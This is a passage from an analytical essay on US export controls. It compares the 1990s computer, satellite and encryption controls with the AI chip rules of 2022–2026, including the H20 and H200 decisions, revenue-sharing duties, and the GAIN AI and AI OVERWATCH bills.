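The satellite law lasted almost as long as Prohibition, even though its obvious winners were in Europe and the American industry opposed it from the start. This seems to conflict with Yandle's theory, which suggests that a restriction with a moral case but no one to profit from it should be weak.

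The satellite controls were easier to defend because they were set by statute. To change them, opponents needed a majority in both houses, and any member who voted with them risked being accused of helping China's missile program. Supporters only had to prevent a vote, and because Congress did not have to renew the law each year, those motivated by security could do so without allies who profited from the controls.

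Satellite makers made progress against export controls once they had allies who could not be accused of caring only about sales. According to CSIS's *The Myth of ITAR-Free*, Robert Gates, then defence secretary, complained in 2010 that some European firms advertised their satellites as free of American controls and were attracting engineers as well as customers. By April 2012 the Defense and State Departments had concluded that Commerce Department controls could manage the risks of many satellite exports. The opponents of the existing controls were now also a mixed coalition of companies that wanted customers and defence officials who wanted healthy suppliers.

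Congress passed the reversal in December 2012 as part of another annual defence law. The law let the president move satellites back to the Commerce Department's list, but only after notifying Congress and determining that each change was in the interest of national security. SpaceNews reported that it also kept an effective ban on exports to China, North Korea and state sponsors of terrorism. People who supported the controls for security reasons could accept the law because it kept this ban, which they cared about most.

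The correction came too late to undo some of the damage. William Reinsch, a former head of export controls at the Commerce Department, said in Via Satellite's *Recovering From ITAR Possibly Tough for U.S. Satellite Industry* (2011), "This is market share that is permanently lost." Once a European firm had designed a satellite without American parts, it had little reason to go back to buying them.

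### Encryption, where the opponents won

Software companies defeated a third set of controls far more quickly. In the 1990s the government restricted exports of strong encryption, which scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Companies wanted to sell it abroad, privacy groups wanted everyone to have it, and both lobbied Congress. By 1999 a bill to lift most of the controls had gone through five House committees. Courts in California and Ohio also let challenges proceed on the ground that the Constitution protects encryption source code as speech, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*.

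The administration opposed the bill but gave way on the policy, announcing in September 1999 that companies could export encryption of almost any strength without giving the government a way to recover the keys. The new rules appeared in January 2000. Diffie and Landau (2000), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, write that the industry saw them as a victory. The policy changed without the bill passing. House committees had produced contradictory versions of the bill, but CCIA, a computer industry group, still credited it with providing "the impetus for this new policy".

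A threat from Congress worked so fast because the controls were agency rules, which officials could rewrite in four months. The alliance between the companies and privacy advocates then broke up because the revised rules largely satisfied the companies. The privacy advocates had lost their richest partner but still had constitutional objections.

### Flexible or firm

The computer and satellite laws make a useful comparison because Congress passed them only a year apart, in the same kind of defence bill and largely out of concern about China, and industry fought both. The 1997 computer law let the president set the performance threshold, which then rose sharply, whereas the 1998 satellite law gave the president no discretion, and its restriction lasted until Congress changed the law.

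Legal form clearly mattered, because Clinton wanted to end the computer controls and a statute stopped him. But it explains only part of the difference. The computer industry was also larger than the satellite industry, its products improved much faster, and it faced no scandal as damaging as the one over Chinese rockets.

An agency rule suits a technology that changes quickly. If Congress had fixed the limit at 2,000 MTOPS and let nobody raise it, exporters would soon have needed licences for desktop computers, and the whole industry would have opposed the law. But officials who can raise a limit because technology has changed can also raise it because a company asks them to, and outsiders can find it hard to tell which happened. When officials raised the limit in 2002, they cited changes in technology, but the evidence fits a company's request much better.

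A statute makes that kind of loosening harder, but it also makes mistakes harder to correct. The satellite law's worst mistake was its breadth. Congress could have banned technical help with Chinese launches without restricting sales to allies, which is close to the policy it adopted in 2012. A narrower statute would have cost American firms less and given its opponents a weaker case. Congress faces the same choice in the chip bills it is now considering.

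Safety supporters also need a limit on training compute to fall as algorithms improve, and neither precedent offers much help with this. All seven changes to the computer limits were increases. The 1997 law would even have slowed a reduction in the notice level, because the president had to write a report and wait before setting any new level. A delay that applied only to increases would have served the law's supporters better.

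## US chip export controls from 2022 to October 2026

The controls on AI chips are agency rules, as the computer limits of the 1990s mostly were, but they have been both tightened and loosened. BIS tightened them in 2023, after Nvidia redesigned its chips to fit under the first limits. In 2025 and 2026 the Trump administration loosened them and claimed a share of the sales revenue. Some of the changes corrected mistakes, while others let Chinese firms buy better chips even though the government had not shown that the danger had fallen.

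### What the first rule measured

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) introduced the controls on 7 October 2022. In the rule, BIS (2022) said that China was using advanced chips to modernise its armed forces, including its nuclear and hypersonic weapons, and to monitor its own citizens. The stated aims did not include preventing a loss of control over AI, so people who supported the controls for AI safety reasons were backing a national security measure from the start.

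A chip needed a licence only if it reached two limits at once. One limit applied to a processing score:

*P* = *b* × *T*

*T* is how many trillion operations the chip can perform each second, and *b* is the number of bits in the longest input or output of each operation. Multiplying by *b* lets officials compare a chip that does many rough calculations with one that does fewer precise ones. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second scores 4,800, the limit BIS set, and so does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations. The other limit, 600 gigabytes a second, applied to how fast a chip exchanges data with other chips.

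For chips that reached both limits, BIS adopted a "presumption of denial", meaning officials refuse a licence unless the exporter gives them a strong reason to grant it. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and required Americans to get a licence before helping Chinese factories make advanced chips.

### Chips designed to fit

According to Nvidia's published specifications, its A100, then a standard chip for training AI, scored 4,992 and exchanged data at 600 gigabytes a second. For China, Nvidia made the A800, which calculated just as fast but exchanged data at only 400 gigabytes a second. It later made a similar Chinese version of its next chip, the H100. This version, the H800, scored about 15,800, more than three times the limit, but was still legal because it exchanged data more slowly.

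Slow links are a handicap because a large training run spreads a model over thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. But engineers can arrange the work so that the chips communicate less. DeepSeek, for example, trained one of its leading models on 2,048 H800s.

The rule was weaker than intended because it exempted any chip with a slow link, however much processing power the chip had. This wasn't regulatory capture, because Nvidia obeyed the rule and did not need to change it.

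BIS corrected the mistake a year later. *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023) announced that BIS would drop the link test, so a score of 4,800 was enough to require a licence. BIS also added a limit on "performance density", which is the score divided by the chip's area. Without this limit, a company could have sold several small, efficient chips that each scored below 4,800 for the buyer to combine. For certain chips just below the limits, exporters had to notify the government, which then had 25 days to decide whether to require a licence. Exports to Chinese companies' foreign branches also required licences.

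*Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reports 43 public comments on the 2022 rule. Companies complained that the rule was too complex and asked for longer warning of changes. BIS simplified the calculation, exempted chips for consumer products and delayed most of the new provisions by 30 days. It rejected a much longer delay because six months' notice of the original rule would have let Chinese buyers stockpile. BIS also consulted its industry advisory committees about the new limits.

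The 2023 rule is the clearest case of honest revision in the history of these controls. BIS listened to the companies, fixed a specific defect and made the rule stricter. In the 1990s, by contrast, every change to the computer limits raised them, which loosened the controls.

The new limits still didn't cover memory speed. When a company runs a trained model, the chip often spends more time waiting for data from its memory than calculating. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored only about 2,400 but had faster memory than the H100. The table shows how the best legal chip has changed, using scores calculated from Nvidia's published speeds.

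| Period | Best Nvidia chips China could legally buy | Processing score | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2022 to late 2023 | A800, then H800 | About 5,000, then 15,800 | Slower links between chips |
| Late 2023 to April 2025 | H20 | About 2,400 | Slower processing |
| April to July 2025 | Weaker chips only | Below 2,400 | Slower processing and memory |
| Mid-2025 to January 2026 | H20 | About 2,400 | Slower processing |
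| From January 2026 | H200 | About 15,800 | Licences and a cap on volume |

The H200 has the same score as the H800 but faster links and much better memory. In principle, Chinese firms could therefore buy better chips in 2026 than at any time since the controls began, although American buyers had moved on to a newer generation, Blackwell.

### The worldwide rule that never took hold

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, BIS extended the controls to most of the world. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule* (2025) calls the "diffusion" rule an ambitious framework for managing how AI spreads. The rule barred sales to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, exempted 18 allies and capped exports to about 120 other countries, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*.

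The Bureau of Industry and Security explained that exporters did not have to comply with most of the rule for 120 days. The Trump administration announced the rule's end in May, just before that period ran out. No company had yet built a business on the caps, so nobody had much reason to defend them.

The administration reasonably complained that the rule burdened industry and offended friendly countries. David Feith, a former national security official who wants strict controls on China, acknowledged in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee that there were "some good reasons" for dropping it. Removing the caps on countries such as India or Poland can fairly be considered a good-faith revision.

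Feith (2026) explains in *AI and the American Dream* that the diffusion rule had absorbed the older restrictions on Chinese companies' foreign branches. When the administration stopped enforcing the rule without formally replacing it, those restrictions apparently lapsed too. A Chinese firm could not buy Blackwell chips for a data centre in China, but its subsidiary in Malaysia or Singapore could buy servers full of them. The gap had been open for about a year when BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales needed a licence.

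This diluted the controls, possibly by accident. It weakened them more than many deliberate concessions did, because Blackwells are much more powerful than any chip the government had agreed to sell to China. A restriction on renting chips remotely, also from the last days of the Biden administration, disappeared in the same way.

In 2025 the Commerce Department extended its blacklist, the Entity List, to any foreign company at least half-owned by a firm on the list. This closed a loophole that let blacklisted firms buy through subsidiaries. According to Feith, the administration shelved the rule after Beijing threatened retaliation. Avoiding a trade war is a legitimate aim, but it was not the purpose of the blacklist, so this looks like conversion, the use of a security rule as a bargaining tool.

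Enforcement has been weak too. Feith cites an Epoch AI estimate that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's AI compute. Federal prosecutors did charge a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro in March 2026 over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to send servers to China through Malaysia, but Feith says that additions to the Entity List in 2026 were on course to be the fewest in a decade. Much of the smuggling took place before 2025, so the earlier administration shares the blame for it.

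### A ban, a reversal and a 15% share

In April 2025 the Trump administration blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 and a similar AMD chip, the MI308, by sending letters to the two companies rather than issuing a new rule. The ban had a good technical reason, because the H20's fast memory made it useful for running AI models on a large scale and the 2023 limits did not cover memory. Judged by whether it fixed a real defect, the ban was another honest revision.

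The restriction on H20 sales lasted three months, until the administration announced in July that it would allow them. In August it emerged that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15% of their revenue from such chips in China. Maginative's *NVIDIA and AMD to Give U.S. 15% of China AI‑Chip Revenue* reports that President Trump told Nvidia's chief executive at the time, Jensen Huang, "I want you to pay us as a country something", and first asked for 20%.

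Nvidia had a strong financial reason to accept the new terms. It had expected to sell about $7.1 billion worth of H20s in the quarter that ended in late April, and the ban cost it about a third of those sales, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025). Under the new terms, it could have made all the sales and owed $1.1 billion. The company said it hoped the rules would "let America compete in China and worldwide".

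Trump called the H20 "obsolete", according to Fortune (2025), but that would also have been a reason not to restrict it in April, since the chip had not changed. Paying the government 15% of sales revenue would not make the chip less useful to the Chinese army either. The reversal was therefore dilution. The government had closed a gap quickly by sending a letter, but officials could withdraw the letter just as quickly, without publishing an explanation in the Federal Register.

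The payment had serious legal problems. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 forbids charging for the "submission, processing, or consideration" of a licence application. Thea Kendler, who helped run the controls under Biden, told Export Compliance Daily (2025) that the legal authority was "murky" even if these were side deals outside the licensing process.

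The Cato Institute thought the constitutional objection would be weaker for chips shipped to China directly from a factory abroad, because the Constitution protects only goods exported from an American state. The ban on licence fees would still apply. But the companies that would have paid had agreed to, and it was unclear who else could sue. In mid-August the Commerce Department was still working out the details.

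### American buyers first

While the White House was easing limits on chip sales to China, some senators tried to tighten them. The GAIN AI Act, led by Republican Senator Jim Banks, would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries under a US arms embargo.

The bill's supporters had different reasons for backing it. Microsoft and Amazon buy huge numbers of Nvidia's chips, and the bill would have given them priority over Chinese rivals, according to Transport Topics' *Nvidia’s Lobbying Pays Off in AI Export Fight*. Security hawks wanted fewer chips to reach China. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, also backed the bill. When the Senate passed it, the group's president, Brad Carson, called it "a major win for U.S. economic competitiveness and national security", according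 to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025). In that statement, Carson used the same terms as the group's partners and did not mention making AI safer.

AI developers can also gain from chip controls. The controls hold back Chinese competitors of Anthropic, whose chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued publicly for them in January 2025. Amodei has warned for years about catastrophic risks from AI. The controls serve Anthropic's commercial interest and address its stated fears, so we cannot tell from its support which matters more to the company.

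Nvidia, the Semiconductor Industry Association (which includes AMD), and the White House opposed the GAIN AI Act. In September 2025, David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, urged Republican senators to drop it. According to Akin Gump's *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025), the administration objected that the bill would undermine its plan to fill world markets with American technology and conflict with its recent deals on chip sales to China.

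The GAIN AI Act's passage depended on its inclusion in the annual defence law, or NDAA. The House passed its version of the NDAA on 10 September 2025, by 231 votes to 196, without the GAIN AI Act, the Chip Security Act or a bill on remote access to chips, according to Akin Gump's *House Advances NDAA With AI Provisions* (2025). The Senate's version, passed on 9 October, included the GAIN AI Act. On 3 December, Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025) reported that negotiators from the two houses had left the act out of the compromise text. Huang met Trump and members of Congress the same day.

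Nvidia lobbied hard, but the bill was easier to block than to pass. Its supporters needed both houses to agree, so its opponents only had to keep the House from accepting one Senate amendment in a very long law. The House had already passed its version of that law without the measure, and the White House had opposed the measure for months. The negotiators might have dropped it even without Huang's visit.

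Opponents also had some good arguments. Nvidia said there was no evidence that American customers were having to wait for its best chips, which Tom's Hardware accepted as technically true. CSIS's *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness* objected that the bill covered even older chips made to comply with export rules. American companies would seldom want such chips, so giving them first refusal would delay sales without helping anybody.

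The bill would have been an unreliable way to deny China chips. Its right of first refusal would have blocked a sale to China only while an American buyer wanted the same chip. Once the cloud companies had all the chips they needed, Nvidia could have sold the rest to China, subject to the usual licences. The bill offered even less to supporters worried about catastrophe, because a chip adds just as much to the world's compute whether it goes to Microsoft or Alibaba.

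### What the H200 rule changed

On 8 December 2025, five days after news that the GAIN AI Act had been left out of the annual defense bill, Trump announced that the government would allow Nvidia to sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for 25% of the revenue. The rule implementing this policy took effect on 15 January 2026.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips with a performance score below 21,000, more than four times the earlier limit. It also set a memory speed limit of 6,500 gigabytes a second, which closed the gap that the H20 had used. But the bureau set both limits to fit existing products. The rule names two chips that qualify, the H200 and AMD's MI325X. By AMD's published figures, the MI325X falls just under both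 limits, with a score of about 20,900 and a memory speed of 6,000 gigabytes a second.

Exporters had to meet several conditions:

- Sales to China must not delay any American customer's order or use factory capacity that would otherwise serve American customers.
- The total processing power sent to China in each model of chip must not exceed half of what American customers have received in that model since its launch.
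- The buyer must not be a military user, must screen its own customers and must name any Chinese companies that will use the chips remotely.
- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States must test a sample from every shipment, on American soil.

The cap is generous because it counts past sales. If American customers had already received a million H200s, Nvidia could send China 500,000 at once, provided BIS approved the licences. But the allowance grows more slowly as American customers switch to newer chips.

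The condition on American orders is close to what the GAIN AI Act would have required. Cloud companies lost in Congress in December, but in January BIS gave them much of what they had wanted. The condition is less secure than a law would be, because BIS can remove it without a vote in Congress.

The rule's purpose also changed. In 2022 BIS wanted to limit China's ability to get advanced chips. In 2026 it described the new conditions as a way to ensure that China's computing capabilities did not exceed those of the United States. The United States can meet that standard even if China's armed forces become much more capable every year.

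In the 2022 rule, BIS also warned that China's policy of merging civilian and military research made it hard to tell which items were for military use, and gave this as a reason for broad controls. The 2026 rule relies on exporters to confirm that their customers are not military, but does not explain why this would now be easier to determine. It also does not assess what the H200 could do for the Chinese armed forces.

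Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, defended the change by saying that "Export controls should evolve with changes in technology" and that selling the H200 under controlled conditions would strengthen American technology. ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau* quotes Trump's reasons: jobs, manufacturing and the benefit to taxpayers. The best version of the argument is that the H200 is no longer the leading chip, so the United States can earn money from it and keep Chinese developers using American products while still withholding the Blackwell from China.

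Feith says the H200 is far beyond anything China can make at scale, and cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, that Huawei would produce only 1–2% as much advanced AI computing capacity in 2026 as the United States. If Chinese factories could supply something similar to the H200, refusing to sell it would only cost Nvidia money. But even if the estimate is several times too low, large numbers of H200s would greatly increase China's supply. The rule therefore clearly weakened the 2022 controls but did not abandon them completely, because BIS could still refuse any licence and the best chips remained off limits.

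### Did Nvidia capture the rule?

The timing suggests that Huang influenced Trump, whom he met shortly before the 15% deal and again five days before the H200 announcement. A Reuters report carried by AsiaOne, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), says the H200 decision followed months of lobbying by Huang and a summit between Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping. The lobbying, the summit or both may have been decisive.

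The terms are better evidence of Nvidia's influence than the meetings are. If Nvidia had controlled the policy, it would presumably have won permission to sell Blackwells, with no 25% charge and no promise to put American customers first. The result was a compromise, much as Peltzman's theory predicts for an official who wants support from several groups at once. Nvidia regained a large market, cloud companies kept their priority as buyers, the Treasury got revenue, and security hawks kept the ban on the best chips.

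Carpenter and Moss would require proof that Nvidia caused the shift, and that proof is still missing. Their term "weak capture" plausibly describes both the H20 and the H200 decisions, but proving it would take documents that show what officials thought before and after they heard from Nvidia.

### Turning an export charge into an import duty

The 25% share needed a better legal basis than the 15% share. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962, which lets the president tax imports that threaten national security, provided one. The White House proclamation *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026), signed the day before the H200 rule took effect, imposed a 25% duty on certain advanced chips.

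The H200 rule requires chips for Chinese customers to pass through the United States, where the government can collect an import duty on them. TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and Nvidia could otherwise ship it straight to China. Under the rule, case-by-case review applies only to exports from the United States, and a chip sent from anywhere else still faces a presumption of denial. The laboratory tests must also take place in the United States. Customs officials charge the duty when the chips enter the country, even if they are bound for Chinese customers (Troutman Pepper Locke, 2026).

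Importers can often claim a refund of a duty, called drawback, when they re-export the goods. The proclamation rules this out, so the government keeps the duty, but it collects nothing when the chip leaves the country and charges no fee for the licence.

This formally avoids both the constitutional ban on export taxes and the statutory ban on licence fees. However, it is very close in substance to the fee that Trump had announced in December, and a court could choose to judge it on that basis. As with the 15% share, somebody would first have to sue, and Nvidia would risk its licences if it did.

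The official reason for the duty fits poorly with its design. According to the proclamation, the United States fully manufactures only about 10% of the chips it needs, and this dependence on imports threatens national security. Yet the duty exempts chips for American data centres, research, start-ups, consumer products, industry and government. White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* describes it as a tariff on chips that are not intended for use in the United States. Chips that pass through the United States on their way to China do not increase its dependence on imports.

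One way to separate the security motive from the economic one is to look for an equivalent rule that brings the government no income. For the H200, such a rule could let an American laboratory check the same specifications in Taiwan, near the factory. BIS may prefer to supervise laboratories in the United States, which is a fair reason to require testing there. But moving the tests to Taiwan would also end the government's income from the sales, unless it found another way to collect. If officials resisted the move for that reason, the testing requirement would be serving to raise revenue at least as much as to protect security.

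### China's own limits

To sell its chips in China, Nvidia needed Beijing's acceptance as well as Washington's approval. By August 2025, China's internet regulator had questioned Nvidia about whether anyone could track H20s or switch them off remotely. By the time BIS eased its rule in January 2026, Sacks had said that China was rejecting the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*).

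Few H200s reached China for months. According to Feith, none had arrived as of April. Quaggin (2026) reported in *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals* that Kessler told Congress in July that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong. Li (2026) reported in *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* that a growing number of Chinese companies had American licences at the time.

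Beijing eased its import restrictions slightly in August. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) describes the first deliveries of Nvidia's H200 chips to TikTok's owner, ByteDance, and the internet company Tencent. The American licences were thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but China required most of them to stay outside the mainland. Tom's Hardware reports in *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* that many went to Hong Kong, which doesn't have enough electricity to run them.

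Nvidia's licensed sales to China came to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026. Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers. Reuters reported that several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s and that around 600,000 more were in storage in Hong Kong. If the sales had included all the stored chips, their average price would have been at most $4,000, far below the price of an H200, so Nvidia had probably not counted most of them as sales. In November, Nvidia disclosed that it had since stopped shipping H200s to China.

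China's chipmakers gain from both American and Chinese restrictions. American rules have kept Nvidia's best chips out of China since 2022, and Chinese rules now limit imports of the next best. With Nvidia's sales restricted, Huawei has overtaken it as China's main source of AI computing power, according to Epoch AI. European satellite makers profited in the same way from American export controls in the 2000s. Huawei can't lobby Congress to keep the American controls, but China's import limits will protect its sales even if Congress removes them.

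Feith denies that the controls are to blame for this. He notes that China built up its solar, battery and high-speed rail industries without any comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance in chips began before 2022. This is persuasive about Beijing's intentions but less so about Chinese companies, which chose Nvidia's chips over domestic ones for as long as they could, until the controls gave them a reason to help Huawei improve.

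The administration's argument for selling the H200 has held up less well. The administration hoped the sales would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, but the Chinese government anticipated this and limited purchases. It seems to be letting in enough chips to relieve the worst shortages while reserving most of the market for domestic suppliers. If so, the sales help Chinese AI developers through a difficult period without making them dependent for long.

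Beijing's limits also kept the damage from the H200 rule small, at least until the autumn of 2026. The rule permits enough sales to weaken the export controls severely, but little computing power had reached the mainland under it. People who support the controls for security reasons can't take much comfort from this, because Beijing controls the remaining restriction. If China's leaders decide they need more compute, they can release the chips in Hong Kong without US approval.

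### Does the Treasury gain from looser rules?

A government that collects 25% of each sale loses revenue whenever it refuses a licence. If customs valued the chips at the full sale price, the $2.4 billion of sales in the October quarter would have brought in about $600 million.

At that rate the chip duty would raise $2.4 billion a year, about 0.05% of federal revenue, which is too little for the government to depend on. Sales would have to grow more than a hundredfold before the duty supplied as large a share of revenue as liquor taxes did in the years after Prohibition.

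The order of events also suggests that revenue was not the original motive. The administration decided to allow H20 sales in July 2025, and the 15% share emerged in August. If revenue had been the main aim, the share would more likely have come first.

The government's share of chip sales may matter more as a justification than as income. A president who relaxes a security rule has to explain what the country gets in return, and can easily point to a payment to taxpayers, as Trump did for the H200. The share rose from 15% to 25% as the chips on offer improved, which could encourage officials to think of each new chip as having a price. A future president who restored the ban would give up a small but visible source of income.

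The charge also works against loosening because it makes American chips more expensive in China. The Tax Policy Center warned in 2025 that the 15% levy would encourage smuggling and give China another reason to make its own chips. People who smuggle H200s avoid the 25% duty as well as the licence requirement.

The Treasury therefore now benefits from looser rules, though less than Nvidia, which keeps most of the money from each sale. If BIS raised the 50% cap or the limit of 21,000 without a new assessment of the military risk, and officials defended the change by pointing to the revenue, that would be good evidence that the Treasury's share had begun to influence the rule.

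### The bills waiting in October 2026

Members of Congress who disliked the H200 decision began looking for ways to take such choices away from BIS. The AI OVERWATCH Act would write limits on the most capable chips into law and require the Commerce Department to notify Congress and certify certain facts before approving sensitive licences. The Remote Access Security Act would extend export law to Chinese companies that rent chips abroad. The MATCH Act would press Japan and the Netherlands to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act would use location checks to combat smuggling.

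In July 2026, three chip bills, including the AI OVERWATCH Act, were added to a package of amendments to the Senate's version of the next NDAA. According to an article on Senator Jim Banks's website (2026), this was a sign of broad support among senior senators. Banks was pushing for the bills with Elizabeth Warren, one of the Senate's most left-wing Democrats, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee had approved versions of all three. Much of the technology industry opposed them, and the administration had not stated a public position.

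In July, Senate Democrats voted against opening debate on the NDAA for reasons unrelated to chips. They objected to the war with Iran and to the bill's cost. None of the three bills had passed by the end of October, so BIS could still change the chip limits as freely as it had in January.

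## The chip bills of November and December 2026

Three bills to tighten the chip controls were still waiting for a vote at the end of October 2026. By 3 December, congressional leaders had agreed to put all three into the annual defence law, the NDAA.

### How a scandal moved the bills

Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive in November after reports of a romance with Alice Huang, a businesswoman whom American authorities suspect of spying for Beijing. Beijing denies that she is a spy. She had been an executive at Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner in Singapore. The US government suspects Megaspeed of helping China obtain restricted chips, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Nvidia reinstated Huang as chief executive eleven days after he resigned, according to Marketplace's *Could Nvidia's scandals lead Congress to rein in chip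 sales?* (2026).

The Commerce Department had already opened an investigation into Megaspeed in 2024 and asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). In June 2025, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list and BIS agents conducted an inspection in Singapore. The Justice Department then took the lead. House Democrats have asked whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. The Justice Department's public statement did not accuse Nvidia or Commerce officials of wrongdoing.

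Officials had suspected this smuggling route for about two years, but Congress had not passed a law. The scandal drew far more attention to the route and made it harder for politicians to side with Nvidia. Negotiators from the two houses had dropped the GAIN AI Act a year earlier, but on 12 November the House Speaker, Mike Johnson, told reporters there was a "developing consensus" in Congress for limiting China's access to advanced chips.

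The bills might have passed without the scandal. All three were in the Senate's package of amendments in July, and White House officials gave congressional staff feedback on export-control measures in late October, according to The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache*. The best evidence that the scandal mattered is how Republican leaders acted afterwards. Tim Scott, whose Senate Banking Committee handles the bills, had not signalled support for them before 3 December, as Political Wire noted. But the congressional elections also took place in November, so the scandal may not explain the whole change.

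Huang answered questions from two House committees on 1 December and was the only witness at the Senate Banking Committee's *Protecting America's AI Advantage* hearing two days later. He acknowledged that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China. Senator Jim Banks complained that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his bill the year before and asked, "and now you're saying you're for it?" *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Huang did not recall the comment.

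### The agency moved first

BIS tightened its rules before Congress could vote. From 19 November, exporters needed a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre that could provide substantial computing power to Chinese companies. BIS also began requiring a licence for all covered exports to Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion".

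The rule limits how much computing power such companies may use at one data centre, or at several linked ones, unless BIS approves more. The limit is a total processing score of 12 million. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit equals roughly 760 of them. That is probably far too few to train a leading model, but plenty to run a trained one.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies have 90 days to get licences. Commercial recommender systems, which choose the videos or products that people see, may qualify for an exemption. This exemption would clearly benefit Chinese social media and shopping companies.

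The new rule restores a restriction on remote access that ended with the diffusion rule in 2025. It's an agency rule, so BIS could withdraw it once attention moves elsewhere. On 20 November President Trump went further. He said "We’re not allowing data centers to go into other countries" and promised "tremendous penalties". He gave no details and had not briefed officials, so the remark was hardly a policy yet.

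### How far the bills had got

According to Faisal, the bills still needed only Scott's approval to enter the final defence package. House and Senate leaders had already agreed to include them. On 4 December the compromise text was still unpublished and neither house had voted on it. Bloomberg had reported that the text might appear within days.

The House had passed its version of the NDAA in July by only 216 votes to 212, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NDAA advances on party lines with nuclear amendments attached* (2026). The wider law could therefore still hold up the chip bills even if most members supported them. If Congress failed to finish before its term ended in early January, sponsors would have to reintroduce the bills.

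Trump's position was unclear. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that the defence law would contain so much the president wanted, including money for the war with Iran, that "Trump is going to have to sign". That is a good reason to doubt a veto, but the White House had helped defeat the GAIN AI Act by pressing Congress to leave it out, and it could try that again until the text was final.

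Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the campaign group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated up to a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. The estimate was made around the time Scott agreed, so the odds may have been better by that evening. Steinhauser also expected Trump to extract concessions.

### The AI OVERWATCH Act

Three Republican and three Democratic senators introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act in April 2026. Under the text Congress published at the time, BIS would have to refuse every licence to export the most powerful chips, including Nvidia's Blackwells, to companies based in China and other countries of concern. BIS could still license weaker data-centre chips, such as the H200, under stricter conditions.

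The main limit was a processing score of 21,000, the same as in BIS's January rule, but the April bill set a stricter limit of 4,800 for chips that first went on sale after 1 January 2026. Nvidia could therefore sell the H200 with a licence, but not a new chip designed for China that scored 20,900. That would have prevented a repeat of the A800 and H20. The stricter limit is one of the first things to look for in the final text.

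For the weaker chips, BIS would send Congress each proposed licence at least 30 days before approving it, or 60 days for those it submitted during the summer. It would have to certify that:

- the buyer would not support a hostile country's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities;
- the sale would not reduce the supply of chips to Americans;
- the sale would not harm America's lead in total computing power;
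- the sale would not harm national security.

Taken literally, the third condition would block almost any large sale, because every chip that reaches China narrows the lead a little. But officials might say that narrowing it slightly did no harm. They would have to give Congress the analysis behind each certification, but the April text did not block a licence if the analysis was poor. The 1997 computer law had the same weakness.

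Faisal describes the 30 days as a window for Congress to block licences. The April text only gave Congress notice and made BIS wait. To stop a licence, Congress would have had to pass another law, probably over the president's veto. Unless negotiators have added an easier procedure, Congress will mainly use the window to embarrass officials.

The April text also cancelled all existing licences for these chips and froze new ones until two weeks after the Commerce Department delivered an "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy". The bill set no deadline for the strategy, so the department could have ended the freeze quickly or kept it for years. BIS could not change the bill's technical limits until two years after the strategy arrived. This wait would have stopped officials from loosening the limits too soon, but also from tightening them if Nvidia found a new loophole.

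Banks's later version is milder in at least one way. The April ban on the best chips had no end date, but a subsequent version limited the ban to two years. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Tech* (2026), a news report from July, says the Senate's version cut this limit to 18 months. Banks's own summary, Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026), says BIS would also have to certify that sales of weaker chips would not give unauthorised users remote access to those chips. The December package reportedly keeps the 18-month limit and adds language on remote access from Senator Dave McCormick.

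American cloud companies could benefit in two ways. First, BIS would have to protect their supply of chips, an idea carried over from the GAIN AI Act. The security campaigners at FDD Action (2026) also supported this, arguing that American firms "should not have to wait in line". Second, the April text let "trusted" American companies send chips to their own data centres in most countries without some of the usual licences, provided they kept at least half of their computing power in the United States. Their foreign competitors would still need those licences. If this exemption survives, the cloud companies will have a strong reason to defend it.

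### The Chip Security Act

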